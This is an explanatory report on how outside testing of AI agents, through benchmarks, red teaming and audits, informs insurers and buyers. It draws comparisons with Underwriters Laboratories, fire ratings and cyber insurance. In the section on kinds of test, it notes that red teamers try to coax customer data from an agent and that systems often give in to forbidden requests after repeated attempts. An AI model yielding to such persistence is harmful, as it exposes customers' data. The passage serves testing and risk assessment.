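# Independent Testing of Deployed AI Systems as Evidence for Insurers and Buyers

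## Why insurers and buyers want outside tests of AI systems

Outside testing of an AI system means that a person or firm other than its developer or seller examines it and reports how it behaves. The evaluator may test only the model, which is the trained program that turns an input into text or some other output. Or the evaluator may test the deployed system, which includes the model, its instructions, the tools and data it can reach, its filters and the people who check its work. Insurers and corporate buyers care mostly about the deployed system because its failures affect customers directly. Insurers use the results to decide whether to cover a system, and buyers use them to decide whether to buy it.

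Suppose a small software company, the vendor, has built a customer-service agent for banks on a large language model that it rents from a bigger AI company. An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. This one explains fees, blocks lost cards and refunds charges up to a fixed amount. The vendor wants liability insurance for it, and a bank wants to put the agent on its website.

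The insurer has never paid a claim on this product. It cannot tell from an application form whether the agent misstates a fee once in a hundred conversations or once in a hundred thousand, or whether a persistent customer could persuade it to issue refunds above the limit. The bank has seen a demonstration and perhaps a success rate from the vendor's other clients, but it does not know how well the agent handles the bank's own fee schedule and angry customers. The vendor knows more than either, but it gains from giving both a favourable answer.

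### The parties and the money

The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. It pays the vendor, and the vendor pays the model's developer. The vendor also pays an insurance premium, usually through a broker, who negotiates for the vendor and commonly takes a commission. The application may then go to a managing general agent, a firm that underwrites and issues policies on behalf of the insurers that carry the risk. Underwriting is deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. The insurers pay the claims and pass part of the premium to reinsurers, who insure them. Armilla is a managing general agent that specialises in AI, and *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) lists Chaucer, Axis Capital, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re as the companies behind its products.

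An outside evaluator runs tests on an AI system. An auditor compares the system, and the company responsible for it, with a written standard, and may issue a certificate stating that a defined system met a defined standard at a stated time. One firm can do both jobs. The vendor may pay for the work, or the underwriter may do it. Newsmax reported in March 2026 that Armilla tests models for weaknesses before it commits to coverage, and that it declines some uses outright, including medical diagnostics.

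How far a test result can be trusted depends partly on the tester's financial incentives. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that testing firms lose too little when they are wrong, whereas insurers pay for their mistakes. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells both certification and cover, so the argument favours his employer's business. It still has some merit. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 AI assurance firms in the United Kingdom, few if any of which are certified by the national accreditation body. But the argument applies less well to a managing general agent than to an insurer, because the agent earns commission on each policy while other companies carry most of the loss. Unless its pay depends on claims, the agent has an incentive to pass too many applicants.

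A tester that certifies a model can face a claim if the model later causes harm. *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a customer guide from the large insurer Chubb, predicts that the tester's professional indemnity policy would respond first. It also predicts disputes over the liability limits in the tester's contract and over whether anyone except the tester's client had a right to rely on the report.

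### What the insurer asks and what the buyer asks

An insurer wants to know how often an AI agent will fail in a way that costs money, how much each failure will cost, and how much the agent will be used. Multiplying these gives the expected loss, which is the starting point for the premium. Of the three, insurers measure use worst. They tend to substitute revenue or company size, and Trout and colleagues point out that a firm with one internal summarising tool may look the same on those measures as a firm with many customer-facing agents.

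The insurer also asks whether its policyholders would fail together. Trout and colleagues cite a figure that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. One defective update could therefore produce claims from many vendors at once, which insurers call accumulation risk. Rare errors that affect every insured agent in the same week are much harder to cover than frequent, inexpensive errors by a single agent.

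The bank can't spread its losses over a pool of agents, so it needs to know whether this agent is fit for this job. It also needs to know whether the agent does the job better than the alternative, which is probably a call centre whose staff also misquote fees. The agent's error rate means little to the bank until someone puts the same questions to the staff. The bank also needs to know who will bear the loss when the agent is wrong.

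The standard example of a company held liable for its chatbot's errors is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, was looking for a flight on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but Air Canada's employees later told him that the airline didn't allow this. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. Law360 reported that the tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

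Writers on AI insurance often cite the case, usually as an example of an AI system inventing a refund policy. But the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it is unclear from the decision whether the chatbot used AI at all. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often language models make things up, though it is better evidence about liability, since the company that deployed the chatbot had to pay. The sum was trivial, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people. Chubb lists this replication of errors among the main ways AI changes losses.

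The bank would be in the same position as Air Canada. It could ask the vendor for an indemnity, a contractual promise to reimburse the bank. Chubb advises buyers to negotiate indemnities and to specify in the contract who is responsible for testing. A small vendor's indemnity is worth only as much as the vendor's assets and insurance, so the bank has a reason to care what the vendor's insurer has found out.

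### The kinds of test

Evaluators have several ways to examine the agent, and each suits a different question.

| Test | What the evaluator does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Runs a standard set of tasks and compares the score with other systems' scores | How does this system compare with others? |
| Performance evaluation | Puts realistic customer requests to the agent, in the mix the bank expects, and counts the errors | How often does it fail under the conditions expected in use? |
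| Red teaming | Tries deliberately to make the agent fail, for instance by coaxing out another customer's data, within agreed limits of access and effort | How badly can someone make it fail? |
| Fault-injection ("chaos") test | Breaks one part on purpose, such as an account record or a connected tool | Does the rest of the system contain the fault? |
| Control audit | Checks settings, logs and staff practice against a list of required safeguards | Are the promised safeguards in place? |

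Benchmarks are cheap and their results are easy to compare, but they measure the bank's agent only indirectly. Trout and colleagues recommend them for initial screening of applicants but consider them much less useful for pricing a particular deployment. Two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates because their instructions, filters and data sources differ, so the model's good score is weak evidence of how either agent will perform.

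The performance evaluation matters most for pricing. It produces a list of failure types with a rate for each, much like an insurer's table of past losses, but the failures come from simulated conversations, so the accuracy of the rates depends on how realistic those conversations are. If the evaluator writes polite, complete questions while the bank's customers write half-sentences about three problems at once, the measured rate will probably be too low.

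A successful red-team attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but Trout and colleagues go too far when they also say that red teaming bounds the upper end of possible losses. Even if every attack fails, someone with more patience, time or access might still get through. Patience does seem to matter, since a system that refuses a forbidden request at first will often comply by the tenth attempt. This is why Trout and colleagues want tests to include long exchanges as well as single prompts.

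A control audit covers what testers cannot learn by talking to the agent. The auditor asks who in the company is responsible for AI risk, whether staff can roll back a bad update, which systems the agent is allowed to access, and how often human reviewers overrule it. The vendor will already have answered many of these questions on the application form, but applicants often give wrong answers, by mistake or on purpose.

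### Too few claims, and the wrong customers

Insurers usually set prices using past claims, but they have few for AI agents. Public databases of AI incidents rarely record what an incident cost, and figures from two years ago describe systems that are no longer sold. In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year, and that insurance had fully covered just over half of those losses. These results are reason enough for an underwriter to be cautious, but they don't provide a failure rate for a banking agent. Insurers have partly filled this gap with simulation, and often write AI policies based on simulated tests of how likely errors are, according to a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026 that appeared in the Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

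Testing also bears on adverse selection, an older insurance problem in which worse risks tend to buy more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them from better ones. Suppose a second vendor sells a similar banking agent with no output filter and no human check on refunds. An insurer that cannot see the difference has to charge both vendors an average price. The careful vendor finds that price too high and goes uninsured, while the careless one buys the policy. Claims then exceed the forecast, the insurer raises the price, and the next most careful customer leaves.

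There are some signs that the conditions for adverse selection exist in AI insurance. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models of similar ability and age. The results varied dramatically, apparently because the companies' safeguards differed. In a survey by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, firms that used generative AI heavily or had already had a serious incident tended to show more interest in cover. This fits adverse selection, though heavy users also have more to insure and would want cover even if insurers knew everything about their risks.

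An outside test lets a careful vendor prove to an insurer that it is a lower risk than a careless one and ask for a lower premium. This works only if the careless vendor cannot buy an equally favorable report from a more lenient evaluator.

### Silent cover and the exclusions of 2026

Most insurance for AI losses is silent cover, meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes them by name. Nobody thought about AI when drafting or pricing the vendor's existing professional liability policy. It might well pay if the agent gave a customer ruinous advice, but it might not. Carrier Management (2026) notes that some employment policies refer to "natural persons", and this wording could leave out a model's decisions. Phil Dawson of Armilla told Newsmax that a property firm tried to insure its AI agent as an ordinary employee and had to take a special policy instead.

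More than 90% of the AI risk that insurance covers is silent, according to an estimate that the Wall Street Journal attributes to the broker Aon. Trout and colleagues give nearly the same figure for AI agents, but three of Trout's co-authors work for Aon, so both figures may come from the same estimate.

Insurers can now exclude generative AI risks from commercial general liability policies, the basic cover a business buys against injury and damage to others. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that much of the US market uses. It published the exclusions in July 2025, and insurers could attach them to policies from January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* gives Verisk's description of the three versions (Jergler, 2026). The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property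 damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to products and completed work.

The exclusion is broadly worded. ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", which covers agents as well as chatbots, and the loss need only arise out of such a system. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) explains that a builder who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job could have a later claim excluded.

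It is unclear how many policies now carry an exclusion. Trades Coverage, a firm that sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level filing records up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, 2026). A filing lets an insurer use a form in a state but does not add it to any policy. The records therefore do not establish the claim in Rosanes's headline, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. AIG and Chubb, both among the filers, have the option to use the exclusions, and an AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically.

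The ISO exclusions matter less for the banking agent than the attention they get would suggest. A wrong answer about a fee causes purely financial loss, which general liability insurance mostly does not cover and which belongs under professional or technology liability insurance. *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, in the National Law Review, reports that some insurers have introduced "absolute" AI exclusions in those policies too. The law firm Fenwick also warns of less visible cuts to coverage at 2026 renewals, through changed definitions and new application questions. Verisk is also considering an optional exclusion for agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insists on doing so.

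### Cover that names AI

The alternative is affirmative cover, insurance that names AI failures as covered. Some insurers add it to an existing policy, often with a low limit, and others sell it separately. The amounts are still small. Munich Re, the German reinsurer, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest deployments will need ten or a hundred times as much. Late in 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, available from January 1, 2027. It addresses most of what could go wrong at the bank: agents that exceed their authority, act without a required approval, expose data or produce inaccurate output.

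A policy that names AI can still cover less than one that doesn't mention it. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems whose workings the policyholder cannot explain. If a vendor insures its AI agent under the first kind of policy and then moves it to a newer model, the test report and the policy may both describe the old version.

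### Who gains from the warnings

Much of the alarm about unpriced AI risk comes from companies that sell products to manage that risk. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that when the Financial Times covered the AIUC report in July 2026, some industry figures called the report's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to push new AI insurance. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, replied that legal liability had held back larger companies' use of AI, and that businesses need to know someone has measured the risk.

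Sceptics can find support in AIUC's own numbers. From 2023 to 2025, its index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while its index of use grew about 350% a year. Over two years, that makes four times the incidents on some twenty times the use, a fall of about 80% in incidents per unit of use. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and they judge accumulation risk to be low or manageable for now. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) repeats a finding by Gallagher Re, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, an AI insurer, that US lawsuits over generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021 and almost any later number of suits would give a very large percentage.

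Some AI claims, however, are large. The solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million over allegedly defamatory statements in its AI search summaries, and families have brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies. Courts may award far less than plaintiffs demand. The exclusions are not conclusive evidence either, because an insurer can file an optional form at little expense. Payments on AI claims would be better evidence, but insurers keep most of those figures private.

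## Electrical goods and cyber insurance: two earlier cases

Insurers had few past claims to go on when they had to price the unfamiliar risks of electricity in the 1890s and of computer crime about a century later. Both times they turned to outside inspection, so the two cases give some evidence of how much it helps.

### Underwriters Laboratories

Fire losses in the United States were rising at the end of the nineteenth century, and builders were wiring homes and shops with equipment that few people knew how to judge. A property insurer paid for a fire whether the owner had been careless or a manufacturer had sold him a bad switch. Testing switches cost money, and an insurer that paid for it alone would also have protected buildings its competitors insured. Insurers avoided this problem by sharing a laboratory.

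William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who had worked as an inspector for Boston's fire insurers, examined the electrical installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. The fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Merrill then opened a small laboratory there with $350 of equipment. He signed his first test report, on a non-combustible insulating material, on March 24, 1894. Electronic Design's *What's the Difference Between UL Then and Now* gives the laboratory's first name as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. It later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Trout and colleagues credit insurers with founding it, while UL's own histories mostly credit Merrill. Insurers paid for it at first, and they had a direct interest in accurate results.

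Today manufacturers pay for the tests. A company that makes toasters sends UL a sample, and engineers check it against a written standard. They may run it much longer than in normal use, or jam the lever to see whether fire escapes from the casing. If the toaster passes, UL lists the design and lets the manufacturer put the UL mark on it. Inspectors then visit the factory unannounced to check that the toasters still match the sample, because a manufacturer could otherwise submit a well-made toaster and sell a cheaper one.

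Insurers came to treat UL's mark as a sign that they could cover a product, and retailers and wholesale buyers began asking for it too, although no law requires manufacturers to meet UL's standards as such. Meanwhile the National Fire Protection Association, which insurers had also set up, was writing model electrical and fire codes for governments to adopt. These codes came to require that an approved outside organisation, such as UL, certify some products. The federal workplace safety agency keeps a list of approved laboratories, so a manufacturer can't satisfy the rule by hiring the most lenient tester.

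Trout and colleagues use the arc-fault circuit interrupter, a device that cuts the current when it detects sparking in a damaged wire, to show how a standard becomes law. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and issued a standard in late 1996, and the National Electrical Code required the device in 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent half or more of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failures fell by only 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, and the device didn't cause all of that drop, because owners also replaced a lot of old wiring. But electrical codes apply mainly to new work, so many older houses never got the device, and the national figure may understate its effect in houses that have it.

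### A score for a town's fire protection

UL's mark is pass or fail, but insurers would rather have a scale for pricing. Property insurers already have one, the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule. ISO, the same office that wrote the generative AI exclusions, uses it to grade how well a community can put out fires. The schedule is based on one that fire insurers introduced in 1915.

ISO's field staff inspect the community and award points in four categories:

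| Category | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Emergency communications | 10 |
| Fire department | 50 |
| Water supply | 40 |
| Community risk reduction, such as fire prevention work | 5.5 |
| Total | 105.5 |

The Texas Department of Insurance's *What is the Public Protection Classification program?* describes a Texas version that adds 4.26 points for training and technology.

ISO adds up a town's points, then subtracts some if the fire department and the water supply are out of balance, because a good fire crew can't do much without water. ISO's *Items Considered in the FSRS* calls this adjustment "divergence". For example, a town with 9 points for communications, 42 for its fire department, 10 for water and 3 for risk reduction would score less than the full 64. ISO then converts the score into a class from 1, the best, to 10, which means no recognised protection. Insurers generally charge less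 in towns with better classes. Bankrate's *How ISO Fire Ratings Impact Your Home Insurance* warns homeowners that a poor rating can raise the premium and in some circumstances lead an insurer to refuse cover.

The City of Orangeburg, in South Carolina, tells residents that insurance data confirm the link between good classes and low fire losses. Trout and colleagues also say that the discounts exist because the schedules work, but their evidence is a finding by the National Institute of Building Sciences that adopting updated building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. That finding supports updating building codes, but it doesn't show whether towns with better fire scores have fewer losses. It also doesn't show whether ISO's separate building-code schedule, which uses more than 1,200 data points to grade how well a community adopts and enforces its codes, works.

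The fire class also applies to the whole town. A house with frayed wiring has the same class as a house with new wiring on the same street, so an insurer still has to ask about the individual building.

### From questionnaires to scans

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking and similar incidents, such as the cost of restoring data. Underwriters traditionally relied on a questionnaire that applicants filled in once a year, with questions such as whether they trained staff to spot fraudulent emails and whether they kept backups. The answers were mostly yes or no, and insurers could not easily tell whether they were true or would still be true in six months.

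Over the past decade, insurers have added scans from outside the applicant's network. SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* explains how a rating firm does this. The firm maps the internet addresses and domains that a company owns or uses, looks for visible weaknesses such as out-of-date browsers, and turns what it finds into a score. It can scan continuously, so an insurer can see a customer's security getting worse during the policy year. Scans take minutes, and Trout and colleagues say that scans and data from cloud providers have made it practical to insure more small businesses. Large companies with complicated risks still get a closer examination.

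The best-known example of a wrong answer on a questionnaire is *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022). International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer with 150 employees, applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy. Its chief executive had to sign a form about the company's use of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, as well as a password. JD Supra reports that more insurers had begun to require multifactor authentication after the ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021.

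Travelers issued the policy in April 2022, and ransomware hit ICS in May. According to Browne Jacobson's *Multifactor authentication*, Travelers discovered that ICS used multifactor authentication only for its firewall and not for its server or other systems. Dark Reading's *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestation of Security Controls* reports instead that investigators found no multifactor authentication. On July 6 Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as though it had never existed. ICS agreed, and the court entered judgment for Travelers on August 26, according to Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully*.

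Because ICS gave in, no court decided whether the answer was a lie or a misunderstanding, or how wrong an answer must be before an insurer can cancel. ICS still ended up with no insurance for the attack. The bank with the customer-service agent faces a similar risk, because a mistake on the vendor's application could remove the insurance behind the vendor's indemnity just when the bank needs it. An insurer that can check an answer after a claim and cancel the policy also has less reason to spend money checking beforehand.

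An outside scan might well have missed the problem at ICS. A scanner can find a login page that faces the internet, but it usually can't detect what an employee needs to get into a server behind the firewall, so somebody would have had to check that from inside the network.

### Do the scores predict claims?

Marsh McLennan, the parent group of the broker Marsh, has tested security scores and individual safeguards against its clients' claims and incident reports. *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* used scores from the rating firm Bitsight, and Marsh McLennan worked with SecurityScorecard on a similar study. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched claims with clients' questionnaire answers, and Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) gave newer results.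 All three companies have an interest in the results, because the rating firms sell the scores and Marsh sells cyber insurance and advice on how to qualify for it.

| Study | Data | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh McLennan, with Bitsight | 12,000 organisations, almost 16,000 company-years, 2018–2021 | Malicious attack reported to an insurer (2.35% a year) | Companies with the lowest scores were 4.8 times as likely to have an incident as those with the highest |
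| SecurityScorecard, with Marsh McLennan | About 12,000 organisations, 2019–2021 | Accidental or malicious incident, or an event that might lead to a claim (3.1%) | Seven factors correlated with incidents, most strongly the security of laptops and other devices |
| Marsh McLennan, 2023 | Questionnaire answers and a year of US claims to November 2021 | Claim, or notice of a possible claim | Companies without automated "hardening" were 5.58 times as likely to have an incident |
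| Marsh, 2025 | Questionnaire answers and claims | Breach-related claim | Companies that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have one |

The Bitsight result is useful to an insurer because it links scores to later incidents. Bitsight scores run from 300 to 750 and above, and risk rose steadily as they fell. Companies at 650–700 were 1.5 times as likely to report an incident as those in the top band, and companies at 500–650 were 3.2 times as likely. Marsh compared each year's incidents with scores from the start of that year.

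But even a very poor score doesn't mean an attack is likely. The average risk was 2.35% a year, and the top band must have been below average, so multiplying 2.35% by 4.8 gives an upper limit of about 11% for the lowest band. In a typical year, roughly nine in ten of the worst-scoring companies reported nothing. An insurer with thousands of customers can still make money from this information, but a buyer choosing one supplier learns much less from it.

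The SecurityScorecard study is harder to use for pricing. Both rating studies used a rank-biserial correlation, which compares every company that had an incident with every company that didn't. A coefficient of −0.3, for instance, would mean that the victim had the worse score in 65% of pairs and the better score in 35%. SecurityScorecard counted a factor as significant if the margin of error around the coefficient excluded zero. In a sample of 12,000, a fairly weak relationship can pass that test.

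Company size is a bigger problem. Large companies have more computers to attack and more weaknesses for a scanner to find, so part of what looks like the effect of poor security may be the effect of size. In the SecurityScorecard study, 1.6% of companies with revenue under $100 million had an incident, against 9.9% of those above $1 billion. This sixfold difference is wider than the gap between Bitsight's best and worst bands, and Marsh's published Bitsight figures do not separate the effect of size from that of security. The SecurityScorecard report is also inconsistent, because its incident rates by company size imply an overall rate of about 3.9%, but it gives 3.1% for the whole sample.

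Neither the Bitsight study nor the SecurityScorecard report is independent academic work, although Bitsight labels its study an "academic paper". Marsh withheld its claims data from both rating firms, which made it harder for them to tune the results but also means that outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Marsh found that four of Bitsight's individual measures predicted incidents better than the overall score did, and Bitsight planned to reweight the score partly on this basis. Reweighting is sensible, but the new score needs to be tested on new claims, since it would naturally perform well on the data used to improve it.

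### Better customers or safer ones

The study of individual safeguards used a simple measure, which Marsh calls signal strength:

signal strength = (chance of an incident without the safeguard) ÷ (chance of an incident with it)

A result above 1 favours the safeguard. Hardening, which here means software that automatically enforces secure settings on a company's systems, scored highest, at 5.58. However, 96% of companies said they already had it, so the figure depends on the few that didn't, and asking about it would distinguish very few applicants. Fixing high-severity software flaws within seven days scored only 2.19, but just 24% of companies aimed to do it, so an underwriter would probably learn more by asking about that.

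The three questions about multifactor authentication did surprisingly badly, scoring 1.25, 0.85 and 0.84. Companies that answered yes to either of the last two had slightly more incidents than those that answered no. Companies that answered yes to all three did better, with a combined result of 1.44. These results fit Travelers' allegation that ICS protected its firewall with a second check but left its server exposed. They also suggest that a yes-or-no question about multifactor authentication was nearly useless unless the insurer asked exactly where the applicant used it.

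None of this proves that the safeguards prevented attacks. Marsh looked at each one separately, and companies that have one safeguard tend to have others. For example, Marsh found in 2025 that companies that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a breach claim, even though rehearsing can hardly stop a hacker from getting in. Tom Reagan of Marsh attributes this to the better security habits and stronger safeguards that come with planning. Another explanation is that well-run companies hold rehearsals and also manage the rest of their security well.

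For an insurer choosing customers, the explanation doesn't matter much, because it can offer well-run companies a lower price whatever makes them safer. But requiring every customer to hold a rehearsal may not reduce the number of attacks. The question about rehearsals also stops being informative once badly run companies learn to give the right answer.

Insurers' loss ratios can't settle the matter either. A loss ratio is claims paid divided by premiums earned. Suppose 1,000 companies each pay $10,000 for cyber cover, or $10 million in total, and their claims come to $7 million. The loss ratio is 70%. If the insurer raises its prices by half and keeps all its customers, the ratio falls to 47% with exactly the same attacks. If it instead keeps its prices the same and drops the 100 worst customers, who made $2 million of the claims, the ratio falls to 56%, but those companies are still being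 hacked, now without insurance.

In the real market, insurers changed their prices, the companies they covered and the safeguards they required at about the same time. Ransomware attacks became more frequent and more severe from 2019, and premiums rose abruptly in 2020 and 2021. Marsh reports that some companies found it nearly impossible to buy cover, while a list of twelve safeguards became a minimum requirement. A later fall in loss ratios could come from higher prices or from turning applicants away, even if no company had become more secure. To show that a safeguard prevented losses, researchers would have to follow the same companies before and after they adopted it, compare them with similar companies that didn't, and include companies that insurers had refused.

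Insurers may not be able to do much to improve security, partly because they pay for only part of the damage. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers 28% of losses in the average breach at an insured business, and report that insurers pass about half of cyber premiums on to reinsurers. If claims divide in the same way, the original insurer saves roughly 14 cents for every dollar of damage it prevents. Policies also usually last a year, so a customer that has improved its security may then switch to another insurer.

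Trout and colleagues, drawing on a history of cyber insurance by Daniel Woods and Josephine Wolff, argue that competition also makes it hard for underwriters to insist on good security. A customer who dislikes the requirements can find a less demanding insurer. Discounts are a limited incentive. Trout and colleagues put the discount for excellent security at up to 25%, which on a $10,000 policy is $2,500 a year, hardly enough to pay for round-the-clock monitoring. They also concede that insurers tend to keep useful data to themselves for commercial advantage, citing *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, among others. Trout and colleagues still think that reinsurers and regulators could overcome these problems by imposing common minimum standards. They suggest that doing so earlier might have reduced the surge in ransomware by spreading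 multifactor authentication. Marsh's figure of 1.44 for companies that used it thoroughly suggests that adopting it just because others have would be a weak defence.

### How AI differs

A toaster stays more or less as UL tested it, but the banking agent may change within a week. The vendor can rewrite its instructions, the developer can update its model, and the bank can change the fee schedule it reads. An evaluator could copy UL's factory visits by checking that the agent still uses the same model, instructions and tools as it did during the test, provided someone recorded them all. But customers will keep asking new questions, and this check can't show that the agent will answer them well. The arc-fault device took about three years to go from a standard to the electrical code, and the vendor might replace the agent's model several times in that period.

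The fire schedule may be easier to borrow from. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar composite score for AI agents, based on safeguards, monitoring, stress tests and company governance. The score would need a rule like ISO's divergence rule, because otherwise a vendor with excellent paperwork could score well even if its agent had no limit on the refunds it could issue.

Cyber insurance is the closer comparison, because networks, like AI systems, change constantly and face attackers who look for ways around each defence. But cyber insurers can compare their scores with years of claims. Marsh's Bitsight study covered almost 16,000 company-years and about 375 incidents, a rate of 2.35%. An AI insurer with 200 policyholders and the same claim rate would see about five claims a year and need 80 years to collect as much evidence. Pooling claims with other insurers would shorten the wait, but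 many of the claims would concern models that nobody uses any more.

AI insurers have one advantage over cyber insurers, because evaluators can measure how often an AI system fails. An evaluator can put thousands of questions to a banking agent and count the wrong answers, whereas a security scanner looks for signs that someone could break in and can't carry out thousands of real attacks to find out. But the evaluator can't count how many of the customers who receive a wrong answer will notice, complain and have to be paid.

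## Munich Re and Armilla: insurers that examine the model

An insurer with few past claims to price from can examine the AI system and base its price on what it finds. Munich Re has done this since 2018. Armilla began as a testing company and has sold cover based on its tests since 2023. Most public information about their methods comes from the two companies, which have an interest in making the cover look sound.

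### What aiSure covers

Munich Re issued the first policy for its AI insurance, aiSure, at the end of 2018, covering a model that detects fraud. Banham (2022), in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*, reports that few customers bought the insurance at first, and that Munich Re set up a dedicated team in 2021 as business picked up.

Munich Re offers three forms of cover. A vendor can guarantee its product's performance to customers and have Munich Re pay what the vendor owes under the guarantee. A company can insure itself against losses from a model it built or bought. The third form covers lawsuits, for instance over discrimination by a model that screens job applicants.

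TWAICE, a German software company, bought the first form. Its software estimates the health of an electric vehicle's battery from data, so nobody has to remove the battery and test it. If the estimate is off by more than 2%, the customer receives a payout. Peter Bärnreuther, a Munich Re underwriter interviewed by Deighan and Diesinger (2025) in *Insuring Non-Determinism*, describes the payout as eight times what the customer paid TWAICE for that battery's estimate. Banham takes it to be eight times the price of the battery, which is much less plausible.

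Michael Berger, who then led the team, explains in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger* (2024) that a policy can pay for each error or only when an error rate crosses a threshold. It pays whatever the cause, so nobody has to prove negligence. Paying for each error allows a vendor to guarantee perfection. Bärnreuther gives the example of a company that guaranteed its software would find every fault in a set of solar panels with no false alarms. He adds that the price of the insurance depends on whether the vendor guarantees 99% or 100%. A buyer can therefore learn from a 100% guarantee who will pay for errors, but not how many to expect.

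### From a performance measure to a payment

A vendor first tells Munich Re what the model does, what type of model it is and how the vendor measures its performance. Munich Re's data scientists then talk to the developers. According to Emerj, which interviewed Berger, the two sides agree on the uses for which the model is valid, and the guarantee doesn't apply outside them. They also agree on a measure of performance, which for a fraud detector could be the share of fraudulent transactions it catches.

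Munich Re next reviews how the vendor built the model. It asks where the data came from, who labelled them and whether the labelling will stay consistent. It also checks how the vendor trained and tested the model and plans to monitor and retrain it. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists unrepresentative training data and drift, a change in performance after testing, among the problems the insurer looks for.

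The performance records come after that. Prosiegel's *Insuring AI*, a set of slides from Munich Re, lists stress tests, variation over time and variation between subsets of the data. Variation matters because a model that catches 98% of frauds every month is easier to insure than one whose rate varies between 96% and 100%.

Munich Re uses these records to estimate a probability distribution for the measure, meaning how likely the model is to reach each level of performance. It then compares the guaranteed threshold with that distribution. For example, suppose a model catches 98.5% of frauds on average and its vendor guarantees 98%. A small shop with 200 attempted frauds a year expects three misses, and the guarantee allows four. If the attempts are independent of each other, the shop will have five or more misses in about 18% of years by chance. A large retailer with 10,000 attempts a year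 expects 150 misses and the guarantee allows 200, so the model would fall short of the guarantee by chance less than once in 10,000 years.

For the large retailer, then, the insurer is mostly covering the risk that fraud will change. But real frauds come in batches, because criminals repeat what works, so luck matters somewhat more than in this example.

The premium depends on how good and how stable the model is. If performance falls below the threshold, the payout grows with the shortfall, which limits what a customer can gain by exaggerating a failure. The vendor keeps the model's predictions so they can be compared with the true outcomes it obtains later. Emerj describes a client whose model flagged harmful social media posts, such as offers of weapons or drugs, for human moderators. If the model did worse than promised, the moderators would have to work longer hours, and the guarantee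 would cover the extra cost.

### How Munich Re estimates the chance of an error

Munich Re says it has developed methods for pricing a model's performance risk automatically, and it refers readers to two research papers. The earlier paper, *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023), estimates how often a model's error will exceed the largest error a user can tolerate. Four of the six researchers behind it worked for Munich Re and two for the University of Oxford.

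Singh and colleagues reverse a technique called conformal prediction. Normally a statistician chooses a level of reliability, say 95%, and conformal prediction gives a range around the model's answer wide enough to contain the true value that often. Their method starts with the range and calculates the reliability.

Suppose a bank has a model that values houses, and it can tolerate an error of $40,000. It runs the model on 999 houses that have been sold and that the model did not see in training. The model is within $40,000 of the price for 950 houses and outside it for 49. In this simple case the method gives:

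estimated failure rate = (failures + 1) ÷ (houses + 1) = 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%

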